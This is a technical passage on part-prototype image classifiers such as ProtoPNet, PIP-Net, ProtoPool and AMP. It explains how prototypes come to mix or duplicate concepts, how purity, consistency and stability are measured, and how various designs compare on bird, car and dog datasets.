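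The vectors in a set compete for patches. Without competition, the vectors for the left and right horn could both match whichever horn is clearer, which would count the same evidence twice. A vector can also withdraw if its part is hidden, as one horn often is in profile. Its weight is

$$g_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m_k-\alpha)/0.1}},$$

where $m_k$ is its best cosine similarity with any patch and $\alpha$ is a learned threshold that starts at 0.2. At that threshold, a best similarity of 0.5 gives a weight of about 0.95, and 0.05 gives about 0.18. The prototype's score is an average over all its vectors, including those that withdrew, so missing parts still lower it.

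On 240 test photographs, the network had a macro-F1 of 0.878, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms for each sex and averages the two results. A version with one vector per prototype reached 0.838, and a simple classifier without prototypes on the same features reached 0.891. The advantage of sets over single vectors is promising but amounts to about nine photographs.

### Whether a better outline makes a part easier to name

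An accurate location can establish which part a prototype stands for, and PixPNet provides some evidence that it helps. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues measured the share of prototypes that fell on the same marked body part in at least 80% of the relevant photographs. With VGG-13 up to the fourth pooling layer, the share was 48.1% using enlargement and 66.9% using their own method on the same network. The new boxes were 72 × 72 pixels, the standard size for this test, so the gain didn't come from a closer outline. With ResNet-50, however, the share fell from 53.5% to 47.9%.

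Finer outlines can also suggest more precision than there is. Deformable ProtoPNet's 16-pixel boxes, like ProtoPNet's rectangles, are accurate only if a patch depends mainly on the pixels at its own position. ProtoViT and the gazelle network use transformers, so an outline that follows a horn exactly may belong to a patch that also encodes the neck. Donnelly and colleagues report the more basic problem that their network sometimes gives high similarity to two pieces that show different things.

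The gazelle example also shows why naming the part may not be enough. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues found prototypes on the horns, the neck and upper chest, and the middle of the body, as well as a few that captured habitat. Field guides describe differences between the sexes in all three body regions. But a male's horns are longer, thicker and more heavily ringed than a female's, and as with the pelican's head, even a perfect outline of the horns does not show which of these properties the network used.

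Sets of pieces may be harder to name than single patches. A set that covers part of the neck, chest and shoulder could describe a heavy build well, or it could be a combination that nobody has a word for. The network's makers named the gazelle prototypes themselves and left studies with working ecologists for the future. No one yet knows whether ecologists who saw only the outlines would choose the same names.

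## Prototypes that mix several concepts

A prototype may match a bird's head in one photograph and, with an equally high score, a wing in the next. Both pictures can show exactly the pixels that produced the match, yet no single name describes what the prototype stands for. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) found such a prototype in a bird classifier, and another whose patches combined heads and throats of different colors. They call a prototype inconsistent if its most activated patches include two separate groups of at least two patches each, with different visual features.

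One picture rarely shows that a prototype mixes several concepts. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* describes two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One matched the head in nearly every photograph, while the other matched the wing, the belly or the feet, depending on the photograph. A user who saw only one patch from each would have no reason to trust one prototype more than the other.

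### How class labels allow mixtures

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, illustrates the cause with clip-art scenes of two children. The children are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither, and a network must tell the happy scenes from the sad ones. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog, but ProtoPNet's cluster cost only requires every happy scene to have a patch near some prototype of its class. Because the labels don't distinguish suns from dogs, the backbone can move both to the same point in feature space. One prototype then meets the requirement in every happy scene, and the classification is perfect.

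A prototype can likewise mix heads and wings in photographs of one bird species. If some photographs hide the head, a mixed prototype can have a lower cluster cost than one that matches only heads. ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per species make mixing somewhat less likely, because a second prototype can match the wings. Nauta and colleagues therefore expect more mixing in networks with few prototypes.

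Training prototypes to separate species may add to the problem, because it pushes them away from features that several species share. The chipping sparrow and the field sparrow have almost the same wing, so a prototype that matched only the wing would be poor at telling them apart.

### Purity, consistency and stability

Researchers use three measures of mixing, all based on CUB's marked body parts. For a given prototype, let $o_i(\mathbf{x})$ be 1 if the mark for body part $i$ lies inside a box around the prototype's best match in photograph $\mathbf{x}$, and 0 otherwise.

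**Purity** comes from Nauta and colleagues. They take the set $T$ of the ten photographs in which the prototype scores highest, use a box of 32 × 32 pixels, and find the part that appears most often:

$$\text{purity}=\max_i\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T}o_i(\mathbf{x}) .$$

A network's purity is the average over all prototypes that it uses. Here are ten invented patches for one prototype:

| Patch | Marks inside the box |
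|---|---|
| 1 | crown, forehead, eye |
| 2 | crown, eye |
| 3 | wing |
| 4 | crown, forehead |
| 5 | wing, back |
| 6 | crown, eye |
| 7 | wing |
| 8 | crown |
| 9 | wing |
| 10 | none |

The crown appears in five of the ten patches, the wing in four, the eye in three, the forehead in two and the back in one. Purity counts only the most frequent part, so it is 0.5 here. A prototype with five crown patches and five unrelated ones would also score 0.5, although a person might be able to describe the prototype in the table as "heads and wings" and find no description for the unrelated mix.

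**Consistency** comes from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. It uses a larger box, 72 × 72 pixels, and all test photographs of the prototype's own species, which in CUB means about 29. If $I_j$ is the set of these photographs for prototype $j$, the frequency of part $i$ is

$$a_i^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in I_j}o_i^{(j)}(\mathbf{x}).$$

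A prototype counts as consistent if some part has a frequency of at least 0.8, and the network's score is the share of its $M$ prototypes that pass:

$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_i a_i^{(j)}\ge 0.8\Big\}.$$

**Stability** comes from the same paper and uses the same box and photographs. It adds random noise $\boldsymbol\xi$ with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same marks:

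$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in I_j}\mathbb{1}\big\{\mathbf{o}^{(j)}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{o}^{(j)}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\xi)\big\}.$$

If the marks stay the same in 20 of 29 photographs, the prototype contributes 0.69.

The box for consistency covers about 10% of the photograph, five times as much as the box for purity, so it can contain several neighboring parts. But consistency has a sharp threshold, and a prototype that lands on the beak in 79% of photographs does not count as consistent. As the formula is written, a prototype can never qualify by matching a part that is hidden in more than a fifth of a species' photographs. The stability formula counts a match as stable if the prototype matches an empty piece of sky before and after the noise, because the box contains no marks either time.

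### What the scores miss

Like any check based on part annotations, all three measures show only where a prototype activates. A prototype that responds to a faint texture with no name on the breast could still have a purity of 1.

The opposite error occurs when prototypes of nameable concepts lower a network's purity. Nauta and colleagues note that some prototypes have a clear meaning but no fixed body part, such as "anything bright blue", "human skin" or "tree leaves".

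A study with human participants suggests that people notice mixtures even when purity is fairly high. Michalski and colleagues used an automatic method to pick the ten PIP-Net prototypes whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. These ten had an average purity of 0.84, yet the 18 participants judged 91.7% of the bird prototypes they saw to be inconsistent. With ten patches, a purity of 0.8 allows eight heads and two wings, and heads of two colors can all contain the same mark. Because the researchers chose the worst prototypes, the result doesn't show how common such mixtures are. Asking people whether a prototype is inconsistent may also encourage them to say yes.

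These measures also require images with annotated parts. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on five datasets of similar-looking classes but could measure consistency and stability only on CUB, because the other four lack part annotations. Hospital images, where a misread prototype could do more harm, would first need their parts annotated.

### How PIP-Net separates concepts

Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to learn what looks alike before it learns any class labels. Each number that the backbone produces at a position is the score of one prototype, so PIP-Net has no stored prototype vectors and no projection. ResNet-50 provides 2,048 prototypes, and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network, provides 768. Nauta and colleagues also changed the last layers of both backbones to give a finer grid, with 28 × 28 positions for ResNet-50 and 26 × 26 for ConvNeXt-tiny.

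Training begins with two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different colors or brightness. Nauta and colleagues chose alterations so that a person would still consider the two versions similar. Training therefore uses human judgments of similarity without anyone labeling parts.

**One prototype per patch.** PIP-Net's softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities. Let $\mathbf{z}'_{h,w}$ and $\mathbf{z}''_{h,w}$ be the lists of scores at the same position in the two views. The alignment loss is

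$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(\mathbf{z}'_{h,w}\cdot\mathbf{z}''_{h,w}\big),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. With three prototypes, suppose the scores are (0.9, 0.1, 0) in one view and (0.8, 0.2, 0) in the other. Multiplying them pairwise and adding gives 0.74, and the loss is 0.30. If both views have scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0), they agree perfectly but the loss is higher, at 0.69. It reaches zero only if both views assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

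**Keeping prototypes in use.** The network could make this loss zero by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. A second term prevents that:

$$L_T=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_{b,d}\Big)+\varepsilon\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the number of prototypes, $B$ is the number of photographs in a training batch, and $p_{b,d}$ is prototype $d$'s highest score anywhere in photograph $b$. The function tanh rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. If a prototype's scores in the batch add up to 0.1, its penalty is 2.3. At a total of 1 the penalty is 0.27, and at 3 it is almost zero. The network therefore has to use each prototype at least once per batch, but gains little from using it more often. This allows a prototype for a common feature, such as sky, to appear more often than one for a rare feature, such as a red crown.

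After ten passes through the data with these two terms, Nauta and colleagues add the usual classification loss and train the whole network for another 60 passes. For each class, the last layer multiplies each prototype's highest score by a weight and adds the results. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can never count against a class. If two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 1.0 have weights of 2 and 3 for a species, together they add 4.8 to that species' total.

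To push unneeded weights to zero, training replaces each class total $t_k$ by $\log(t_k^2+1)$ before the final softmax. The exponential in the softmax cancels the logarithm, so the probability becomes

$$P(k)=\frac{1+t_k^2}{\sum_j\,(1+t_j^2)} .$$

An ordinary softmax would give the second class 98% if the three totals were 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, so lowering the other two would help little. The modified version gives it 85%, so removing weights that wrongly support the other classes still helps. In the bird classifier, more than 99% of the weights ended up at zero.

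If a photograph contains none of the prototypes, every class total is close to zero and PIP-Net can leave it unclassified. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on photographs of cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs. With those thresholds, it wrongly accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs.

None of these terms directly prevents a prototype from mixing concepts. If PIP-Net assigned every head patch and every wing patch entirely to the same prototype, the alignment loss would be zero. The pressure to keep hundreds of prototypes in use and the backbone's existing tendency to represent heads and wings differently both work against this, but only indirectly, so mixtures can still form. Michalski and colleagues found mixtures in PIP-Net and split them using users' labels.

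### How much the backbone explains

PIP-Net has by far the highest purity in the comparison that Nauta and colleagues published and Michalski and colleagues largely reprinted. The last column shows how much purity varied between the prototypes of a network:

| Network | Backbone | Average purity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
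| ProtoPShare | ResNet-50 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| PIP-Net before learning class labels | ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| PIP-Net before learning class labels | ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.92 | 0.16 |

With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net improves on ProtoPNet by 0.19. Switching PIP-Net's backbone to ConvNeXt adds another 0.29, so more of the total gain comes from the backbone than from the method. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt benefits from its first layer, which cuts the image into separate small squares, and from having fewer channels than ResNet-50. Separating the effects of backbone and method would require testing ProtoPNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, which the comparison does not include.

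The table only weakly supports the idea that fewer prototypes lead to more mixing. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and ProtoPShare has 400, but their purity is nearly the same. ProtoPool and ProtoTree each have 202, yet their purity differs by 0.22.

Purity also rises when PIP-Net learns class labels, even though labels are supposed to cause the mixing. One possible explanation is that training on labels drops many prototypes that don't help to identify a species, and these may be the least pure.

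The finer grid probably helps as well. On a 7 × 7 grid, a best match can be located only to within 32 pixels, the full width of the box. Even when a prototype always responds to the beak, its box will miss a beak that lies near the edge of a square. On PIP-Net's grid, the positions are only 8 or 9 pixels apart. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) retrained PIP-Net on a standard 7 × 7 grid and let only the last stage of the backbone adapt. The retrained network's purity was 0.35, lower than ProtoPNet's. Because the grid and the amount of training both changed, the drop doesn't show how much the grid alone contributes.

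*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* also compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 backbone, a 7 × 7 grid and PRP instead of enlarged maps. PIP-Net was the most accurate on birds, with 74.0%, and its prototypes usually matched clearly different places within a photograph. But in all three networks, individual prototypes matched body parts inconsistently, and PIP-Net was only slightly better than the others. The evaluators could often guess a prototype's meaning from one image, but then found that the nearest training patch showed something else.

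That evaluation also has weaknesses. It deliberately used training conditions that were not ideal for any of the networks, and all three were less accurate than in their original papers. It also changed the definition of consistency, averaging the frequencies of the parts instead of taking the highest. If the average includes parts that a prototype never touches, a prototype that always hits only the beak would score 1/15, so the low scores may partly reflect the formula. Still, the evaluation used the whole test set, and its results disagree with PIP-Net's high purity, which is a good reason not to judge a prototype by its ten best patches.

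### Improving consistency across a species

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* measured consistency for several networks and then tried to raise it. For ProtoPNet, between 15.1% and 31.6% of prototypes were consistent, depending on the backbone. In other words, at least two-thirds failed the test. These are the results with ResNet-34:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
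|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| Revised, with separate class scores | 67.5% | 69.9% | 83.6% |
| Revised, with separate class scores and aligned layers | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

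The revised ProtoPNet measures the similarity between a patch and a prototype by their dot product. It also adds a loss term that makes the prototypes of a species differ from one another, and uses some new training settings.

Separate class scores address the problem of the two sparrows' wings. In ProtoPNet, a prototype's score can affect the totals of all species. The new version counts it only toward its own species $k$, with positive weights that add up to 1:

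$$\ell_k=\sum_{j:\,\mathbf{p}_j\in\mathbf{P}_k}\frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_{i:\,\mathbf{p}_i\in\mathbf{P}_k}e^{w_i}}\;s_j .$$

A chipping sparrow prototype that also matches the field sparrow's wing no longer affects the field sparrow's total. As expected, the change gave prototypes more close neighbors among those of other species, raising the average from 3.9 to 8.5 with ResNet-34.

The last row adds the loss term that makes deep layers keep the early layers' pattern of similarities between positions. This term raised a measure of agreement between the two patterns from 12.4% to 70.8%, but it raised consistency by only 3.1 points. Of the 55.5-point gain in consistency from the original ProtoPNet to the final network, 37.8 points came from the routine revisions and 14.6 from the separate class scores. The loss term contributed least, although it has the most elaborate justification. It added more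 with VGG-19, at 6.1 points.

Consistency and purity can rank networks differently, so a claim that one network has clearer prototypes than another may depend on the measure. For example, ProtoPool has lower purity than ProtoPNet, but higher consistency with each of the five backbones tested.

The paper also argues that consistency and accuracy rise together, since a network that compares a head with a stomach is likely to make mistakes. Its results support this, as species with more consistent prototypes were easier for ProtoPNet to classify. However, the link is not reliable. When Carretero and colleagues removed two components from OPAL, accuracy barely changed, but consistency and stability fell markedly.

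### Prototypes for whole branches of the tree of life

Mixing is harder to avoid when a class contains different kinds of things. *What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) introduces HComP-Net, a network that classifies animals by following the evolutionary tree from branch to branch. It uses prototypes to choose a branch at each fork, and biologists would like each prototype to show a trait that all species on that branch share.

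A classifier can succeed without finding traits shared across a class. To recognize the cat family from photographs of lions and bobcats, it could use one prototype for the lion's mane and another for the bobcat's spots. Every photograph would match one of the two prototypes, but neither trait is common to both species. Manogaran and colleagues call such prototypes over-specific.

HComP-Net uses PIP-Net's alignment loss and adapts its second term so that a prototype has to appear at least once in every species on its branch, not just once in the batch. A separate part of the network then flags prototypes that remain over-specific. It takes a prototype's highest score in each species and multiplies these scores. For three species with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08, so one species without the trait is enough to get the prototype flagged. Flagged prototypes stay in the classifier,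 and the flag is a warning to biologists not to interpret them as shared traits.

Manogaran and colleagues used a stricter version of purity. They took the ten best patches from each species on a branch and gave each body part its lowest frequency in any species. If the eye appears in 50% of the patches for one species and 70% for another, it counts as 0.5. The best part then gives the prototype's purity. On 190 bird species, with backgrounds removed from the photographs, they obtained these results:

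| Network | Purity | Prototypes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HPnet, an earlier tree-based network | 0.14 | – |
| HComP-Net without the new loss or flags | 0.68 | – |
| With the new loss only | 0.72 | – |
| With flags only | 0.75 | 21.4% |
| With both | 0.77 | 16.5% |

Where the network flagged prototypes, the purity figures exclude them. In the full version, the flagged prototypes had a purity of only 0.29. The gap is partly due to how purity is defined, since a prototype that is absent from one species will land in arbitrary places there and get a low minimum. But the network found these prototypes without using any part marks, so a similar check might be possible in fields where no one has marked the parts, provided the classes belong to known groups.

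Most of the improvement over HPnet was present before Manogaran and colleagues added the loss or the flags. They credit PIP-Net's training method, and report that a finer grid alone (28 × 28 positions) did not help HPnet. HComP-Net's accuracy on the same birds was 70.0%, compared with 83.4% for PIP-Net and 36.2% for HPnet.

People still had to name the prototypes that had high purity. Two species of pelican shared a prototype on the head, and Manogaran and colleagues proposed that it captured the white crown. They state that such descriptions are human interpretations.

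### Prototypes taken from a finished network

PIP-Net, the revised ProtoPNet and HComP-Net all train the backbone along with their prototypes. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, instead take an ordinary classifier that someone has already trained and divide its last layer into prototypes. Such a classifier has a list of weights $\mathbf{v}$ for each class. It multiplies each patch $\mathbf{z}$ by these weights, adds up the products, and averages the result over all positions to get the class's logit. Tan and colleagues write the weights as a sum of $K$ prototypes:

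$$\mathbf{v}=\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_1+\dots+\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_K,\qquad \ell=\operatorname{avg}(\mathbf{z}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_1)+\dots+\operatorname{avg}(\mathbf{z}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_K).$$

The sum is exact, so the network's predictions stay the same. To find the prototypes, Tan and colleagues first apply non-negative matrix factorization to the patches of a class. This method rebuilds every patch by adding a few basic patterns, without subtracting any. Because the patterns can't cancel one another, they tend to correspond to parts. With three patterns per species, the researchers found the head, the belly and the wing. With five, they also found the legs and the breast.

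The patterns alone cannot reproduce the weights, so Tan and colleagues divide the remainder among the prototypes in a way that keeps each prototype's heat map as similar as possible to the original pattern's.

With ResNet-34, 62.3% of the prototypes were consistent and stability was 79.5%. Tan and colleagues report the best consistency on four of five backbones, but they compared their method only with the revised ProtoPNet, not with its improved versions, which reached 70.6% consistency. Their method's stability is higher than that of either the revised ProtoPNet or its improved versions.

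A method of this kind can't improve the features it explains. If the backbone represents heads and wings in the same way, no division of the last layer will separate them. Tan and colleagues concede this, and Janusz and colleagues likewise say that their results depend on the quality of the backbone. This limitation matters less than one might expect, at least for birds, because an ordinary ResNet-34, trained without prototypes, yielded four times as large a share of consistent prototypes as ProtoPNet did with the same type of backbone. Much of the separation between body parts may already exist in ordinary networks, and ProtoPNet may fail to preserve or use it.

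The remainder is a more serious problem. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a ResNet-34 with three patterns per class reached 16.4% accuracy before Tan and colleagues added the remainder and 75.1% afterwards. Most of the information that distinguishes the classes was therefore in the remainder, not in the patterns that look like parts. The heat map for a head prototype may still show a head after the remainder is added, but the user can't see from it what the remainder contributed.

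Janusz and colleagues' network, ProtoQuant, also leaves the backbone unchanged but adds a new classifier on top. It first learns a collection of vectors, called a codebook, without using class labels. It matches each patch to the vector that points in the most similar direction and moves that vector closer to the patch. After many repetitions, the vectors represent the kinds of patches that the backbone produces, and ProtoQuant uses them as prototypes. A last layer with no negative weights connects them to the classes, as in PIP-Net.

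ProtoQuant's prototypes had an average purity of 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's. With ConvNeXt-tiny, ProtoQuant identified 87.6% of the birds correctly, close to the plain backbone's 88.4%. In the test by Sacha and colleagues, which alters everything outside the box, its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet.

But ProtoQuant needs many prototypes to reach this accuracy. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten with the largest weights for each species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. They conclude that in an unchanged feature space, the information that distinguishes the species is spread over many prototypes. Training the reduced network further brought accuracy back to 86.1%.

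## Redundant prototypes and explanations that are too long

Looking at each of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes for ten seconds would take about five and a half hours. Many would probably repeat earlier ones, because nothing in ProtoPNet's training makes a species' ten prototypes differ from one another.

### How three prototypes end up on one head

The cluster cost counts only the closest match in each photograph. If one prototype already matches the head closely in every photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the cost stays the same wherever the species' other nine prototypes are. The separation cost penalizes only matches with other species, so a second and a third prototype can match the same head without penalty.

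The classification loss can favor such copies because the model adds up the scores. In the sparrow example from Chen and colleagues, the head prototype scores about 2.5 higher than its Brewer's sparrow counterpart. Suppose the wing and breast prototypes led by only 0.5 and 0.3. One prototype for each part would give a total lead of 3.3, but three head prototypes would give a lead of 7.5, and so a higher probability for the correct class.

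A user who sees three prototypes match the same head may take them for three independent reasons, but if the head is misleading evidence, all three are wrong. ProtoPNet's pruning step targets prototypes that match several classes, so it does not remove these duplicates.

Duplicate prototypes also occur across species. Elhadri and colleagues explain that some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. A network with separate prototypes for every class has to learn the same part again for each class in the group.

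### Neural collapse as an explanation

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace redundancy to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of ordinary classifiers. Even when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident. The features of each class then shrink toward their average, and the averages of different classes spread out evenly. If $\boldsymbol\Sigma_W$ measures the spread of features within a class and $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, Jia and colleagues' account is

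$$\boldsymbol\Sigma_W\to\mathbf 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf p_{c,k}\to\boldsymbol\mu_c\ \text{ for every prototype } k \text{ of class } c .$$

In other words, once all the patches of a species lie at one point, its prototypes have nowhere else to go.

Many designers try to prevent redundant prototypes by adding a loss term that penalizes similarity between them. Jia and colleagues object that this penalty discourages similar prototypes but doesn't rule them out. The classification loss keeps pushing the prototypes together, and it can outweigh the penalty late in training.

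The account plausibly describes a tendency, but Jia and colleagues go too far in calling redundancy a "geometric inevitability". Researchers first described neural collapse in networks that summarize each image in one feature vector, whereas ProtoPNet has 49 patches per photograph and uses only the best match for each prototype. The loss therefore does little to make the features of a wing patch and a head patch the same. Tan and colleagues could also separate heads, bellies and wings within single species in an ordinary trained ResNet-34, which would be impossible if the patches had collapsed completely. Jia and colleagues' experiments compare finished networks and do not track the shrinkage during training. The cluster cost and the summing of scores might be enough to explain the duplicate prototypes.

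### Merging and sharing prototypes

The simplest way to shorten the list is to let several species use the same prototype. ProtoPShare (2020) starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes. It counts two prototypes as similar if they respond alike to the training photographs, even if their vectors are far apart. It keeps one prototype from each similar pair and connects it to the classes of both. The paper reports up to three times fewer prototypes, and the version in Nauta and colleagues' purity comparison had 400 for the 200 bird species.

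ProtoPool, introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), has all classes draw on one pool of prototypes from the start, so it does not need an already trained ProtoPNet. Early in training, each class uses a weighted mixture of the prototypes, and the network learns the weights along with its other parameters. The weights gradually concentrate until each class has a definite selection of prototypes. On average, 2.73 classes share each prototype.

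*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) describes ProtoTree, which replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each fork holds one prototype and sends the photograph along one branch if the prototype is present and along the other if it is absent. During training, the photograph takes both branches, in proportion to how strongly the prototype is present or absent. If the first prototype is 90% present and the next one 80%, the end point behind both receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the photograph. Each end point has its own class probabilities, and the prediction is their average, weighted by the share of the photograph each end point receives. The user follows only the main path to read the explanation. In a balanced tree with 202 prototypes, each path would have about eight, a manageable number.

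The tree also uses the absence of prototypes as evidence, which Chen and colleagues tried to avoid. The lack of a red crown is a good reason to rule out a species, but a user learns very little from the absence of a prototype that nobody can name.

Carretero and colleagues collected accuracies for these networks, and the consistency scores in the last column, partly from earlier publications:

| Network | Prototypes for 200 birds | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Accuracy, dogs | Consistency, birds |
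|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 79.2% | 86.1% | 77.4% | 28.3% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 86.4% | 74.1% | 9.9% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% | 88.9% | 71.7% | 35.7% |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2% | 86.6% | 58.9% | 16.4% |

A network can do well on birds with a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes, although different backbones may account for some of the gains. The small networks did worse on dogs, and on flowers ProtoTree reached only 17.5%. Five ProtoTrees together come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks and have about half as many prototypes as ProtoPNet.

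ProtoPShare's low consistency suggests that merging can make prototypes less consistent. Two prototypes can respond alike to the training photographs because they show the same part, or because they respond to different parts that usually appear together. In the second case, merging shortens the list but makes the remaining prototype harder to name.

### Prototypes at right angles

Other designers keep several prototypes per class and force them to differ. TesNet gives each class a set of "basis concepts", which are prototypes that should be at right angles to one another in feature space. A loss term encourages this. If the columns of $\mathbf P_c$ are the prototypes of class $c$, each of length 1, such a term can take the form

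$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_c\big\|\mathbf P_c^{\top}\mathbf P_c-\mathbf I\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. Two prototypes with a cosine similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the loss, and two at right angles add nothing. Further terms separate the classes from one another and pull patches toward the prototypes. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, TesNet was the most accurate network on cars, with 92.6%, but on flowers it scored 83.4%, about 12 percentage points below a plain ConvNeXt-tiny.

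TesNet's term is one of the soft penalties to which Jia and colleagues object. Their own network, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), replaces it with a strict rule. AMP keeps the $K$ prototypes of a class on the Stiefel manifold, which is the set of all matrices whose columns have length 1 and are exactly at right angles:

$$\mathrm{St}(D,K)=\{\mathbf U\in\mathbb R^{D\times K}:\ \mathbf U^{\top}\mathbf U=\mathbf I_K\}.$$

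After every training step, the algorithm corrects the prototypes so that they satisfy the rule again. They can never all point the same way, however strongly the classification loss pushes them. The total for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_{c,k}\,\max_{h,w}\big(\mathbf u_{c,k}^{\top}\mathbf z_{h,w}\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf u_{c,k}$ is a prototype, $\mathbf z_{h,w}$ is the patch at position $(h,w)$, and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a weight that cannot be negative. Each step of training also subtracts a small fixed amount from every weight and sets it to zero if it would become negative. A class starts with ten prototypes and loses those that contribute too little. Most bird photographs ended up with three active prototypes and most car photographs with four.

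Two more loss terms act on the activation maps. One rewards maps that concentrate on few positions, and the other penalizes overlap between the maps of different prototypes. Jia and colleagues tested each component on birds by removing it, using a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained on wildlife photographs:

| Version of AMP | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 76.8% | 49.2% |
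| Without the right-angle rule | 85.2% | 65.0% | 44.2% |
| Without the learned weights | 87.9% | 75.8% | 47.6% |
| Without the term for concentrated maps | 87.0% | 73.2% | 47.8% |
| Without the overlap penalty | 88.1% | 74.6% | 48.6% |

With the same backbone, ProtoPNet reached 84.0% accuracy and the best other prototype network reached 86.6%. The right-angle rule clearly helps most. But consistency and stability do not measure redundancy, since a network with ten copies of a beak prototype could score perfectly on both. The direct evidence that AMP's prototypes differ comes from a few published pictures and 50 participants who rated the diversity of the parts.

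AMP's strict rule also ties its prototypes less closely to real photographs. ProtoPNet projects each prototype onto a training patch, but doing this in AMP would destroy the right angles between prototypes. AMP instead shows the training patch that scores highest for the prototype, and that patch can contain much that is unrelated to the prototype's direction.

### Whether different vectors are different concepts

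Prototypes at right angles to each other can still be mixed and redundant. For example, in a two-dimensional feature space with head patches at (1, 0) and wing patches at (0, 1), two prototypes along the axes represent heads and wings separately. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they remain at right angles, but each has a squared score of 0.5 with both head and wing patches. Each prototype then mixes the two concepts, and they are redundant because their squared scores are the same for each kind of patch.

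At any single position, the squared scores add up to 1 before and after the turn, so their sum can't be used to distinguish the two pairs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and added the two terms for activation maps to reduce it. In this example, their formula for the class total also helps because it takes the maximum for each prototype separately. With equal weights, a photograph with a head and a wing gets a total of 2 from the separate prototypes and 1 from the mixed ones. Squaring creates another ambiguity because patches that point in opposite directions get the same score.

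The OPAL network tests how much right angles achieve alone. Its fixed prototypes are always perfectly perpendicular. Carretero and colleagues measured how often the prototypes of the correct class peak at the same position in a photograph:

$$\mathrm{SPC}=1-\frac{(\text{number of different positions})-1}{(\text{number of prototypes})-1}.$$

If five prototypes peak at only two positions, the score is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Like PIP-Net, OPAL applies a softmax at each position, so the prototypes' scores there add up to 1. Without this softmax, the average on birds was 77.3%, meaning that five perpendicular prototypes peaked at about two positions. The softmax lowered the average to 1.7% on birds, and from 93.2% to 1.0% on cats and dogs.

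OPAL's classification rule helps to explain the result. The network collects each prototype's highest score in a list, rescales the list to length 1 and compares it with a target for each class. The target for class $c$ is

$$\mathbf a_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf p_{c,j},$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class. It asks for equal scores from all of them. If only one of five prototypes responds, the similarity to the target is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, and if all five respond equally it is 1. Carretero and colleagues prove that this favors spreading the evidence over the prototypes. But a single patch can score highly on five perpendicular axes, just as a point on a map can be far north and far east. Without the softmax, one striking patch can therefore satisfy the whole target.

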